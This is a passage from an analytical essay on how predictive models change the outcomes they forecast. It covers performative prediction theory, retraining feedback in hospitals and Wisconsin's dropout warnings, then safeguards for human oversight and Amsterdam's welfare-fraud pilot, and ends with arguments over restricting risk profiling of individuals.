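Calibration, the match between predicted and real rates, is no better as a check. The same paper proves that if a model is calibrated on the old data and stays calibrated once doctors act on it, then either each group gets the same treatment as before, or the treatment makes no difference to the groups whose care changed. If the model predicted that 30% of a group would survive under the old care, and 30% still survive under the new care, the new care did not help or hurt them on average.

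The qualifier "on average" matters when patients vary more than they do in the proof. Among people with the same 30% score, the new care could save some and kill as many others while the model stayed calibrated. The result also allows a useful model to be well calibrated in use. Its builders could try to predict what will happen after doctors respond to it, but those predictions would disagree with the old records.

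### When hospitals retrain on the results

A model that helps doctors prevent deaths may at first only look less accurate, but it can become less accurate if the hospital retrains it on the new records. Suppose patients with very low blood pressure often die, and a model learns to flag them. Doctors give those patients extra care, and many survive. A new model trained on these cases learns that low blood pressure isn't very dangerous, although it still is for anyone who doesn't get the extra care.

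Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem in 2023, using HealthDay's count of 130,000 critical-care admissions in two American health systems. They kept each model's threshold at the point where it caught 90% of true cases, and measured what happened to its specificity, the share of the other patients whom it correctly leaves unflagged. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three situations:

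- A hospital used a model that predicts death, then retrained it once. It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.
- A hospital used a model that predicts sudden kidney injury, then built a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital used both models at once. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

The second result is the most surprising, because nobody had used the death model before. Doctors who prevent a kidney injury also prevent some deaths, so using the kidney model had already changed the records the death model learned from. A hospital with a dozen models would struggle to tell which one was distorting the data for the others.

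The wide ranges partly reflect the simulation's assumptions about how often doctors follow a model and how well the treatment works. Hospitals rarely know either in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. They suggest that hospitals may have to record when a model influenced a patient's care. A developer could then at least separate the patients who were never in much danger from those who survived because somebody acted on a warning.

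### The mathematics of performative prediction

Retraining changes the model, the new model changes what people do, and their changed behavior alters the data for the next round of retraining. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this process stabilizes.

They write θ for a model's parameters, such as the weights in a regression, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when an institution uses that model. The loss, ℓ(Z; θ), measures how wrong the model is about a case Z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

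PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Here θ appears twice, so changing the model changes the outcomes as well as the predictions.

A model can be "best" in two senses. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data it brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

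Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of customers. If everyone paid the same interest rate, 60% of the riskier group and 40% of the safer group would default. (Real default rates are much lower, but these numbers simplify the arithmetic.) The lender instead charges higher interest to customers with higher predicted risk. Each percentage point by which a group's predicted default rate is above or below 50% raises or lowers its actual rate by a quarter of a point from that baseline.

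A model trained on the old records predicts that 60% of the riskier group will default. The lender raises that group's interest rate, and 62.5% default. The retrained model predicts 62.5%, the lender raises the interest rate again, and 63.1% default. After a few more rounds, the model is stable, with predicted and actual default rates both at 63.3%, but it is not optimal.

| Model | Predicted default rate, riskier group | Actual default rate, riskier group | Average squared error |
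|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old records | 60% | 62.5% | 0.235 |
| Stable | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| Optimal | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |

The optimal model exaggerates the risk by five percentage points and still has the smallest error, because it pushes the two groups' default rates further from 50%, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain. The safer group gets cheaper loans and gains as much as the riskier group loses. Even so, a lender that cared only about prediction error would have a reason to make its risky customers riskier.

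Retraining settled in this example because each change was a quarter the size of the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it always settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The loss must be curved, so that the average error grows at an increasing rate as the parameters move away from their best values, and γ is its minimum curvature. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 when the condition holds. Roughly, retraining settles on the stable model if people's outcomes don't react too strongly to the model's predictions.

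If people react strongly to a model's predictions, repeated retraining may never settle. Suppose every untreated patient gets a disease, every treated patient avoids it, and doctors treat whenever the predicted risk is at least 50%. If the model predicts 100%, doctors treat everyone and nobody falls ill. The retrained model then predicts 0%, so doctors stop treating and everyone falls ill. The next model predicts 100% again, and the cycle repeats.

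### Why a settled model can still be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when outcomes react weakly to predictions and the loss is well behaved. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that, in general, a stable model can be far from optimal. The two results are compatible because the models are guaranteed to be less close as outcomes react more strongly.

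A more serious problem is that even the optimal model only minimises prediction error, and the loss function usually doesn't include deaths. The first model correctly predicts that 30% of the 100 patients flagged as poor prospects would survive with treatment. Doctors see the low figure and withhold treatment, and 10% survive. The retrained model predicts 10%, doctors again withhold treatment, and 10% survive, so further retraining changes nothing.

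This model is stable and perfectly calibrated for these patients, but using it causes 20 extra deaths in every 100 of them. No one can detect the mistake from the new records because they include no flagged patients who got the treatment. A doctor who trained after the change might believe that such patients nearly always die.

More sophisticated tests of accuracy don't avoid this problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the real outcomes. Passing such a test doesn't settle whether a predictor is valuable, a question the paper also raises.

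### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

The best field evidence comes from schools. In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which uses more than 40 facts about each student in grades 5 to 8 to predict whether the student will finish high school on time. It labels about 11% of them high-risk. Counsellors can then offer those students tutoring or other help, which is supposed to keep the prediction from coming true.

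Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked predictions of on-time graduation for about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of the students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. The AUC was 0.80, which is good for a prediction made four years ahead, but it doesn't show whether the labels helped anyone.

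The researchers compared students just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label. A student gets this label if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a small margin for error, is below 78.5%. Students near the cut-off are nearly identical except for the label, so the comparison is almost like an experiment. Those labelled high-risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those labelled moderate-risk (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6).

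A five-point gain for everyone with the label would mean about 360 extra graduates a year, but the data are also consistent with no effect or slight harm. Only 1,888 students were close enough to the cutoff to be compared, so even a statewide system with years of records couldn't show whether the label helped.

The accuracy figures couldn't have shown whether the labels changed outcomes either, because a label that raised the high-risk group's graduation rate from 65% to 70% would barely have changed the AUC. The system's scores were too pessimistic, and most of that error probably came from the model. Successful warnings would also make the scores too pessimistic, but a label adds at most 12 points to the graduation rate, and white students with scores of around 35% graduated at a rate of 80%, a gap of 45 points.

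The researchers also tried a newer method called predicting from predictions. An analyst predicts graduation from everything the system knew about each student, then adds the system's own score and checks whether the forecast improves. If schools ignored the score, adding it should make no difference, since it only summarises facts the analyst already has. If schools acted on it, it might improve the forecast. This test also couldn't rule out that the score had no effect.

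A label could also harm a student. Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student who thinks her schools probably considered her high-risk, told The Markup (2023) that with such labels "you're not even giving them a chance". A prediction may be self-fulfilling if teachers expect less of the labelled student, and self-defeating if the label gets the student a good tutor. The 4.8-point estimate is an average that would include both kinds of student.

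Perdomo and colleagues doubt that Wisconsin needs individual scores. They built a second model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average test scores. The 11% of students it ranked as most at risk graduated at a rate of 68%, compared with 61% for those picked by a model that also used facts about individuals. Both groups had plenty of room to improve, so a programme that raised graduation rates by five percentage points would produce about as many extra graduates in either. But the school-level model would be more likely to miss a struggling student in a good school. Still, five high schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and staff there hardly need an algorithm to know that their students need help, but there is a shortage of help that works.

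Trials elsewhere support that reading. When researchers randomly assigned 73 Midwestern schools to use an early-warning system or not, the system slightly reduced chronic absence in its first year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. That trial tested the combined effect of prediction and advice.

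### What should overseers monitor?

A hospital or school that checks its model every year will usually check its accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that the American and European medicines regulators both recommend monitoring AI tools after release, but seem to focus on predictive performance. Such monitoring can detect broken software or a change in the patients. But a model can also score well by causing the deaths it predicts, and a supplier whose contract depends on the AUC would have no incentive to object to being judged this way.

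Poor accuracy is just as hard to interpret. Epic's sepsis model, whose AUC outsiders put at 0.63, missed 67% of patients with sepsis, according to Liu and colleagues. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that such a result could in principle mean the warnings worked, because patients drop out of the count if doctors act on a warning and prevent their sepsis. Suppose 100 patients would have developed sepsis and the model flagged 60 of them. If doctors prevented 40 of those 60 cases, 60 cases would remain, and the model would seem to have missed 40 of them, or 67%. It's hard to believe that doctors prevented two-thirds of the cases the model flagged, so the model was probably just poor, but the AUC alone can't rule out the possibility that its warnings worked.

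Some researchers are trying to detect performative effects from the data a system produces as it runs, as in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024). Such a method could alert an overseer that a model is changing outcomes, but the overseer would still need to know whether people were better off.

Answering that question requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the theory of performative prediction compares the results of using different models but has no term for using none. Comparing patients before and after a hospital adopts a model is a start, although a new drug or a mild winter could also explain a fall in deaths. A randomised trial is much better. Without one, overseers can at least record how many people in each risk group get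 treatment and how many survive, starting before the model is in use. In the first hospital, these records would have shown doctors withdrawing treatment from the flagged patients and survival falling from 30% to 10%, while the AUC went up.

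## What makes human oversight of predictive models work better?

A doctor who treats one patient at a time would never notice that survival among flagged patients had fallen from 30% to 10%, so somebody at the hospital has to collect the figures. Many governments nonetheless rely mainly on the person handling the case for oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human input.

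Green argues that most research suggests people can't do the checking that human oversight policies expect of them. He also argues that promising human checks makes it easier to adopt tools that nobody should adopt. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a black man after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed a bad investigation and said the software hadn't failed, although he had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies that supplied the system deserved more of the blame than the detective.

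The claim about research is a little too strong, since Allegheny's screeners caught many scores that were too low. But the other objection would stand even if reviewers corrected every inaccurate score. If people object to a tool because it extends surveillance, correcting its errors leaves the surveillance in place and makes the tool harder to criticise.

### What an agency would have to prove

Green wants the agency to justify the tool before anyone uses it. The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the tool is, as he believes predictive policing is. It would then consider how much individual judgment the decision requires and whether the tool has passed open and rigorous tests. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of judgment and the tool is unreliable, while the agency can rely mostly on software if the decision needs little judgment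 and the tool is reliable. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency adds the tool only if experiments show that it improves their decisions. Those experiments would start with volunteers and then involve the agency's own staff.

The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology since 2018.

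This requires strong evidence for the tool but none for the officials who would decide without it. Liu and colleagues point out that an office without a model still has some way of deciding, such as a judge's discretion or a list of priority groups, which could be more or less biased than the model. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm doesn't oblige anyone to keep the old system. The experiments also need cases with known outcomes, so an experiment on bail would leave out everyone whom judges had jailed.

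### The people around the reviewer

Green's experiments would test how a person works with a tool. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends more on how the professionals who use a tool relate to each other, to its developers, and to the people they make decisions about. A screener who is unsure about a family might ask a colleague, but Banks worries that a precise-looking score will make asking seem unnecessary.

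The essay argues for its theory but doesn't test it. Some of its evidence is about chatbots that flatter their users, which is a different problem from risk scores. A small study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), gives the theory modest support. Four groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer idea of their job and of the system's weaknesses, and a chance to talk to other overseers.

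If Banks is right, we can learn little about offices where people consult each other by studying volunteers who work alone. But good relationships between colleagues can't fix a badly chosen target variable, and people who get on well may share the same bad habit. An agency could address both concerns by testing whole teams with and without the tool.

### Which safeguard addresses which failure?

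| Measure | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Silent trial, in which the model scores real cases but nobody acts on the scores | The model is less accurate locally than its seller claims |
| Randomised introduction | Nobody can separate the tool's effect from other changes |
| A random group decided without the score | The tool alters the records that people use to judge it |
| Random checks of unflagged cases | Nobody looks for the cases the model missed |
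| Logging and later scoring of overrides | The override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right |
| A human judgment recorded before the score appears | The score sways the reviewer before she has formed a view |
| Workload limits | Reviewers have no time to find errors |
| Appeals that correct every similar case | One fault harms thousands of people, who each have to fight it alone |
| Criteria for stopping | A poor tool stays in use because nobody defined failure |

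### Trials before and after launch

A hospital could have run Epic's sepsis model silently, hiding its alerts from doctors, and compared those alerts with what happened to its own patients. The trial could have revealed which cases the model missed and what share of hospitalised patients triggered an alert, which outside researchers later put at 18%. When doctors act on an alert and the patient doesn't develop sepsis, it can be unclear whether the alert was false or the treatment worked. A silent trial avoids this problem because nobody acts on the alerts.

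But it can't show what staff will do with the scores. To find out, an agency can first give the tool to a randomly chosen group of staff. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that randomised which caseworkers could see a program's suggestions about the best employment scheme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions, which no test of the program's accuracy would have revealed.

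The agency can keep the comparison going by deciding a random share of cases without the score. Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits, so a result from the first year may not last. The cases decided without the score also give developers some records that the model hasn't influenced, which they need when they retrain it.

Wisconsin's dropout system labels roughly 7,000 students a year as high-risk. If the state had withheld the label from a random half of them for one year, it could have estimated the label's effect on graduation with a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. The comparison of students near the cut-off had a margin of almost 7 points either way.

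### Checking the flags and the people nobody flagged

Suppose the 100,000 people in the opening example are benefit claimants, and the model flags 10,700 claims as probably incorrect. An auditor draws 400 flags at random, investigates each one thoroughly and finds 30 incorrect claims, so 7.5% of the flags were right. The standard error, which measures how much this share would vary from one random sample to another, is

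√(0.075 × 0.925 / 400) ≈ 0.013

The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 5% to 10%, so between 530 and 1,080 of the 10,700 flags are likely to be right. At thirty minutes a claim, the audit takes 200 hours, compared with 5,350 for checking every flag. A sample of 1,600 would take four times as long and only halve the width of the interval.

The auditor would get the same result whether the model had found 80% of the incorrect claims and missed 200, or found 29% and missed 2,000. The auditor samples only flagged claims, and every missed claim is among the 89,300 that the model didn't flag.

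She therefore needs a random sample of unflagged claims as well. If the model missed 2,000, a sample of 400 should contain about nine of them. If it missed 200, the sample should contain about one, with a 41% chance of none. So 400 checks can reveal a very poor model but can't reliably estimate a small number of misses. With 4,000 checks, she would expect to find about nine of the 200, which would put the total between 90 and 380. Those checks would take 2,000 hours, and an office without that much staff time could concentrate on claims just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common.

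These checks work for benefit claims because a claim is already correct or incorrect when the auditor reviews it. For bail, the auditor has to wait to see what released defendants do, and can't find out what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges often jail flagged defendants, so most of the missing outcomes are theirs.

### Giving reviewers a better chance

Researchers could study Allegheny's faulty scores only because there was a record of what the screeners had seen. A useful log contains the score as displayed, the model version, the decision and the reason for it. Once outcomes are known, the agency can calculate how often its staff override right and wrong recommendations, much as Angelova and colleagues did for judges. Green also wants agencies to check overrides for racial disparities. The agency should be careful about using the log to discipline individuals, because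 if managers punish only the overrides that turn out badly, staff will soon learn that agreeing with the model is safer.

Green also cites experiments suggesting that people work better with an algorithm when they must make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. This also creates a useful record of what the reviewer would have done alone. But it takes longer, and people may stick to their first answer, as participants in Grgić-Hlača's experiment usually did.

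A workload limit sets the minutes per case first, then caps the number of flags at what staff have time to review. An office with 1,070 hours and thirty-minute reviews can handle 2,140 flags, so it would have to raise the model's threshold until it got no more than that. It also has to decide what happens to flags that nobody reviews in time. If it lets them lapse, it misses some incorrect claims, but if it stops payments until review, claimants go without money because the office is short of staff. The workshops run by Faas and colleagues suggest that 15 seconds per answer is too little, but they didn't compare different workloads, so they don't show how much time is enough.

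### Appeals and reasons to stop

An ordinary appeal settles one case, as Nick van Terheyden's did with Cigna. A stronger appeal would require the institution to find everyone affected by the same fault and correct their cases too. Australia's Robodebt refunds show that this is feasible when the fault lies in a rule and there are records of where officials applied it. A stronger appeal wouldn't help a defendant whose record is accurate but whose predicted offence never happens, because there is no common fault to search for.

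Appeals may also do little to make people trust a system. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly. An appeal can still be worth having if it gets people their money back.

Some tools stay in use for years because nobody decided in advance what would count as failure. The Dutch police began testing a crime-forecasting system called CAS in 2015, used it nationally from 2017 and dropped it in December 2025. Welingelichte Kringen's *Politie gestopt met algoritme dat criminaliteit voorspelde*, a Dutch news report, quotes the police as blaming a lack of clear goals and measurable success criteria. The national audit office had found in 2022 that CAS didn't meet basic requirements.

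A usable criterion for stopping a model includes a number, a date and a named person with the power to act. For example, an agency might agree that its director will switch the model off after 2,000 cases unless its flags are right more often than the caseworkers' own. Legal doubt can also be a reason to stop. Finland's benefits agency, Kela, ended a pilot that looked for benefit fraud because it didn't want to be the first to test the limits of the law, according to Demokraatti's *Yle* (2026), a Finnish newspaper report.

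### Is it ethical to randomise?

Several of these measures depend on chance, and many people object to lotteries when someone's liberty or rent money is at stake. A defendant is entitled to a decision on his own case, and unlike a patient in a drug trial, he can't decline to take part.

But a person can still make the decisions when a lottery is used. In Dane County, chance determined only whether the judge saw the recommendation, and she decided every case. The objection is much stronger against releasing flagged defendants at random, because any future victims haven't consented either. It also has some force against withholding a warning that would probably help a student.

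An agency can reduce the problem by randomising only where its staff don't know which option is better, such as in cases close to the threshold. It can also make sure that randomisation never gives anyone a harsher decision, such as jail, than they would otherwise have received. In an audit of unflagged claims, checking someone's payslips while her benefit continues is far less intrusive than visiting her home.

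Refusing to randomise can leave an agency unable to tell whether its tool works. More than ten years after Wisconsin launched its system, researchers still couldn't say whether the label helped. An agency that gives an untested tool to everyone is also experimenting on people, and it learns less than it would from a randomised trial. This is a good argument for randomising who sees a score, but a much weaker one for randomly releasing people accused of violence. It doesn't justify testing a tool whose use would be wrong even if it worked.

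### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used more of these safeguards than most cities. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model that would pick out welfare applications likely to contain errors, which caseworkers had been doing themselves. Investigators could demand bank statements from a flagged applicant, summon her or visit her home, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted to run fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them.

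The city chose a type of model that people can read and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, describes three layers of human review. One officer would check whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another would investigate, and an employee from a different department would decide. The city also wrote work instructions to keep staff from trusting the model too much, and trained them to use its output.

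The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data-protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The city dropped some variables, including age, in response to the council's objections. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it considered disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

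Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran effectively a silent trial on eleven months of applications. Staff re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by investigative journalists, found that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The caseworkers were also biased, but against Dutch people and women.

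Lighthouse Reports also shows how much depends on the definition of fairness. These are its figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not needing investigation whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
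| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. These results can conflict because the base rates differ. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data needed investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones.

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged among Western and non-Western applicants. It retrained the model with more weight on Western applicants who had needed investigation and less on non-Western ones, and did the reverse for applicants who hadn't needed it. This nearly closed the gap. But the two groups then differed more in the share of flags that were wrong, and a bias against parents, which the city hadn't looked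 for, also grew.

In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also reversed, making it 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The extra flags probably came from a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, chance alone would produce a gap between the sexes at least this large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men,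 chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The accounts differ on whether the city could still compare the model with its caseworkers. According to Pulitzer Center, a human would review the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process, which made a comparison impossible. If Lighthouse Reports is right, a random group of applications handled the old way would have been very useful for comparison.

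In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager had wanted about another year to improve it. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

This can be read as a success for oversight. The city checked whether the model was fair and better than the caseworkers, found it was neither, and stopped within months. Group statistics exposed the bias. The three layers of human review could hardly have found it, because an officer can't see a difference between groups in one applicant's file.

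Critics doubt that the approach could ever have worked. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes. Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can really establish discrimination only after it has occurred. The silent trial is a partial counterexample, since it found bias without harming applicants. But the corrected model passed when tested on old applications and failed on new ones, so the city discovered the reversed bias only by using the model on people who needed the money.

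One pilot with a badly set threshold can't prove that every such model would fail, but the city had good reason to stop this one. The city handled public approval less well. City council members first heard about the project in the month the pilot was due to begin, after years of work, and one of them later wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to meet people in person. Under Green's scheme, they or the public could have refused permission. Stopping the pilot also sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's own test had found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

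## Should predictions about individuals be restricted more than detection?

Amsterdam tested Smart Check thoroughly and found that it didn't work. Many institutions don't test their models this thoroughly, so critics of predictive AI have usually had to prove harm themselves, one system at a time. Some of these critics now want stricter rules for predictions about people than for detection.

### Seven objections

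Wang and colleagues make the most systematic case. They read 387 news stories, papers, reports and web pages and found 47 likely examples of predictive optimization, their term for decisions about individuals based on machine-learning predictions. From these they picked eight that were widespread, had serious consequences, were still in use and had enough documentation to study. The eight include COMPAS, the Allegheny child-welfare tool, HireVue's job assessments and Facebook's suicide predictions. They raise seven objections:

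- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and tutoring won't change that.
- The model predicts a stand-in for what matters, such as re-arrest instead of crime.
- The people in the training data differ from the people the model scores. Courts across the United States use a tool that its developers built from a small sample of defendants in Ohio.
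- Nobody can predict people's lives very accurately, partly because people do some things, including some crimes, on the spur of the moment.
- Error rates differ between groups, and changing the algorithm leaves the social causes of the difference in place.
- People can't properly contest the result. Explaining scores and hearing appeals would take up much of the staff time that the software was supposed to save.
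- People adapt their behaviour to get a better score. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and most can guess the safer answer.

Wang and colleagues argue that developers can't engineer these problems away, because they arise from the basic steps of building such a model. They say that sellers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that it isn't legitimate to make decisions about people with a system that doesn't deliver them. They conclude that anyone who wants to use predictive optimization should first have to answer all seven objections, with the help of a list of 27 questions.

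Evidence can overturn this presumption. How much evidence a system needs depends on the stakes. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday and sends them adverts needs very little. Governments need more than private firms, and a system that imposes a burden, such as jail, needs more than one that offers an opportunity, such as a university place.

The evidence for the presumption is thinner than its supporters sometimes suggest. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a blog post about the paper, reports that every objection applies to all eight systems, but the paper rates the evidence as only partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations of objection and system, including all seven for the life-insurance model Velogica. Wang and colleagues attribute this to secretive developers and a shortage of published research. That is a good reason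 to make developers publish their evidence, but it doesn't show that their systems fail. The eight may also be worse than the other 39, since scandals tend to produce a lot of documentation.

Several of the objections also apply when people decide without a model. Job applicants rehearse for interviews, interviewers judge them on stand-ins for good work, and rejected applicants rarely learn why. The paper says that social outcomes are hard to predict "with or without machine learning". If so, the objections count against any decision, including a judge's, that depends on predicting someone's future.

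### A ban, and a principle

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) goes further and calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and welfare. It defines risk profiling as estimating how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule. The ban would cover hand-written rules as well as machine learning, even when a human makes the final decision. It would also cover police forecasts about places and welfare scores that claim to detect past fraud.

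Under international human-rights law, treating people differently on grounds such as ethnicity is discrimination unless there is a reasonable and objective justification. Amnesty International argues that records of past crime and fraud reflect past discrimination, so scores that use them will do the most harm to groups that have already suffered from it. It accepts that reducing fraud is a legitimate aim, but thinks the evidence that profiling reduces fraud is too weak to justify the harm. A human reviewer doesn't solve the problem, because the unequal treatment begins when the system selects whom to investigate.

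Some cases support restricting predictions about individuals more than detection. Rotterdam's own evaluation found that its welfare-fraud model was only slightly more accurate than random selection. Sweden suspended its system after investigations found that it wrongly and disproportionately flagged marginalised groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026).

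But Amnesty's report also wrongly claims that a simple correlation provides no meaningful evidence of how likely someone is to break a rule. A car insurer can predict that young drivers will crash more often without knowing why. The report argues more convincingly that a correlation can be real and still be a bad reason to investigate somebody.

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, for example, used a risk profile to decide which students to check for misuse of a grant, based on their age, their type of education and how far they lived from their parents. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that supports responsible profiling, tested the three factors and found no statistical support for age or type of education. Distance from parents did help predict misuse, but Algorithm Audit judged it unsuitable too, because it was strongly correlated with having a migration background. Amnesty objects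 to testing the factors after the fact at all, since nobody could say why DUO had chosen them. Still, without the test, DUO could have gone on claiming that all three factors worked.

Another objection applies even to accurate, unbiased predictions. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether using COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Jailing people before trial because of their predicted risk is a form of "precrime", or locking them up for something they haven't done. Critics say this fails to treat a defendant as a responsible person who could still choose to obey the law. Narayanan doesn't take a side, but he thinks the argument about racial disparities has drawn attention away from this objection.

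The precrime objection is strongest when a prediction lengthens a sentence, as it may have done for Eric Loomis. At bail hearings, it is harder to object only to risk scores, because judges who jail defendants as dangerous are also predicting, with or without software. The objection doesn't apply to a score that estimates whether someone has already committed benefit fraud, but Amnesty's proposed ban would cover that score too.

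These positions therefore differ on what better evidence could achieve. An agency that proved its fraud score was accurate, fair and open to challenge would have answered Wang and colleagues, but Amnesty would still want evidence about the individual claimant before anyone opened an investigation.

### When a prediction is all you need

The best-known reply to the objection that predictions don't tell you what to do comes from Kleinberg and colleagues. In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), they divide the value of an action into two parts, which in words are:

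gain from acting = direct gain, given the outcome + (change in the outcome caused by acting × value of that change)

Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so to decide whether to carry one, you only need to know how likely it is to rain. Kleinberg and colleagues think many important policy decisions are like this.

Their main example is hip and knee replacement for Americans on Medicare. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year goes through the operation for little benefit. The researchers trained a model to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year.

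It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues point out that this makes nearly four in five of the refusals mistakes. The policy might still be justified, since a scarce operation may do more good for someone with a better chance of living. But the model treats everyone with the same risk as benefiting equally, and it leaves out what patients want. Somebody in constant pain might accept a 20% chance of dying within the year in return for an 80% chance of walking comfortably. Instead of applying the prediction as a rule, a doctor could tell her the risk and let her decide.

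Wang and colleagues say they know of no real problem in which the effect of the decision doesn't matter. Benefit fraud comes close, because investigating a claim filed last month can't change whether it was correct. Jailing a defendant or charging a borrower more interest, however, can change what that person does. The umbrella argument works better for detection than for most predictions about people because a decision can't change an existing fact.

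### What is the alternative?

Another common reply is that human judgment is noisier than a model and at least as biased. Wang and colleagues accept that it is inconsistent, costly and biased, and Amsterdam's test of its own caseworkers supports this. The simulated bail rule described earlier achieved large cuts in either crime or jailing, which suggests that restricting prediction could mean giving up large benefits. A fair presumption has to let developers use results like these as evidence.

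The bail simulation wouldn't be enough to rebut the presumption, though. It shows what might happen if courts followed the model, but judges often don't. Most of the "crime" it counted was failure to appear in court. Research that Wang and colleagues cite found that reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed appearances without jailing anyone, so a model that outperforms judges can still be a worse option than reminders.

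Institutions can also use simple rules instead of a model or human discretion. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to categories of people, including health workers and the old. Age strongly predicts death from the disease, so the rules used prediction, but anyone could understand them and argue about them. Health workers got priority partly because they had put themselves in danger for others, a reason that a model of mortality would leave out.

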